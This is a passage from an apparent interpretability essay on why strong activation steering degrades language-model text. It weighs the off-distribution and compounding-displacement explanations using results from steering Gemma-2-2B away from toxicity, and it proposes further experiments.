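These results can't isolate compounding, because steering fewer tokens also produces fewer unfamiliar activations. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, came closer to isolating it by varying which tokens they steered while keeping the number of steered tokens and the coefficient fixed. They steered Gemma-2-2B away from toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions. One method picked tokens at random, and another picked those whose activations pointed least toward the target behaviour.

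| Share of tokens steered | Choice of tokens | Perplexity | Repeated three-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.0 | 1% |
| Half | Random | 30.2 | 4% |
| Half | Least aligned | 24.5 | 2% |
| 80% | Random | 39.9 | 9% |
| 80% | Least aligned | 27.8 | 3% |
| All | – | 41.2 | 9% |

In Eshraghi and colleagues' separate tests of toxicity and emotion, steering the least aligned tokens also changed behaviour more than steering random ones, so weaker steering doesn't explain the better text. They attribute the damage from steering every token to displacement that accumulates over the sequence. But the random and targeted methods add the same vector the same number of times, so a simple sum of the displacements can't explain why their results differ.

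The off-distribution account can explain why steering only the least aligned tokens would degrade text less. Suppose natural activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along the steering direction, and steering adds 3. A token at −2 moves to 1, which is ordinary, but a token at 2 moves to 5, which is extreme. Steering only the least aligned tokens avoids the most extreme values. I think this is some of the better evidence for the off-distribution account, although the group didn't measure distance from natural activations. All the runs also restored the activation's length, limited its position along the steering direction and penalised repeated words, which may have affected some tokens more than others.

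Luikham's tests on Wikipedia articles remove the effect of bad output, because the steered model always reads the article's text instead of its own. Some learned vectors still made its predictions useless, so steering can do severe damage even when the preceding text contains no mistakes from the model. The effects of altered keys and values at earlier positions could still build up. If they do, predictions should get worse further into an article, whereas unfamiliar activations at each token should do roughly the same damage throughout.

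The opposite test is to stop steering once the text starts to repeat, recompute the stored keys and values without the vector, and let the unsteered model continue. If the model kept repeating itself, the existing text alone would be enough to sustain the loop.

### Where the explanations overlap

These explanations can describe stages of the same failure. For example, an unfamiliar query might draw attention away from a price, the model might then write the wrong number, and the rest of the answer might build on that number. Repairing any one stage could improve the text, so an improvement doesn't rule out the other explanations.

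Some disagreements about why strong steering degrades text are only about wording. Suppose later layers detect politeness along a direction in which natural activations rarely move more than one unit, and steering moves the activation ten units. One researcher could say that the activation is unfamiliar, and another that the vector has disturbed politeness. If the later layers respond ten times as strongly as they would to one unit, we would expect the same text under either description. The descriptions differ only if the layers respond in a way we wouldn't expect from their behaviour on natural activations, for example if steering switches on a neuron that no natural input activates.

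The conditional version of the off-distribution account overlaps even more with the other explanations. A query that matches the wrong word, or an activation that belongs to another topic, is by definition unnatural in its context. Diverted attention can therefore count as a case of the account, but this reduces the account to little more than the claim that the wrong internal state produces the wrong text.

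The marginal version can be tested. Researchers could replace a model's activation with a natural one from another text, chosen to match the steered activation's position along the steering direction and to lose as much of the original content. Both activations would misrepresent the context, but only the steered one could lie outside the natural distribution. If they did equal harm, the steered activation's unfamiliarity would not be adding to the harm.
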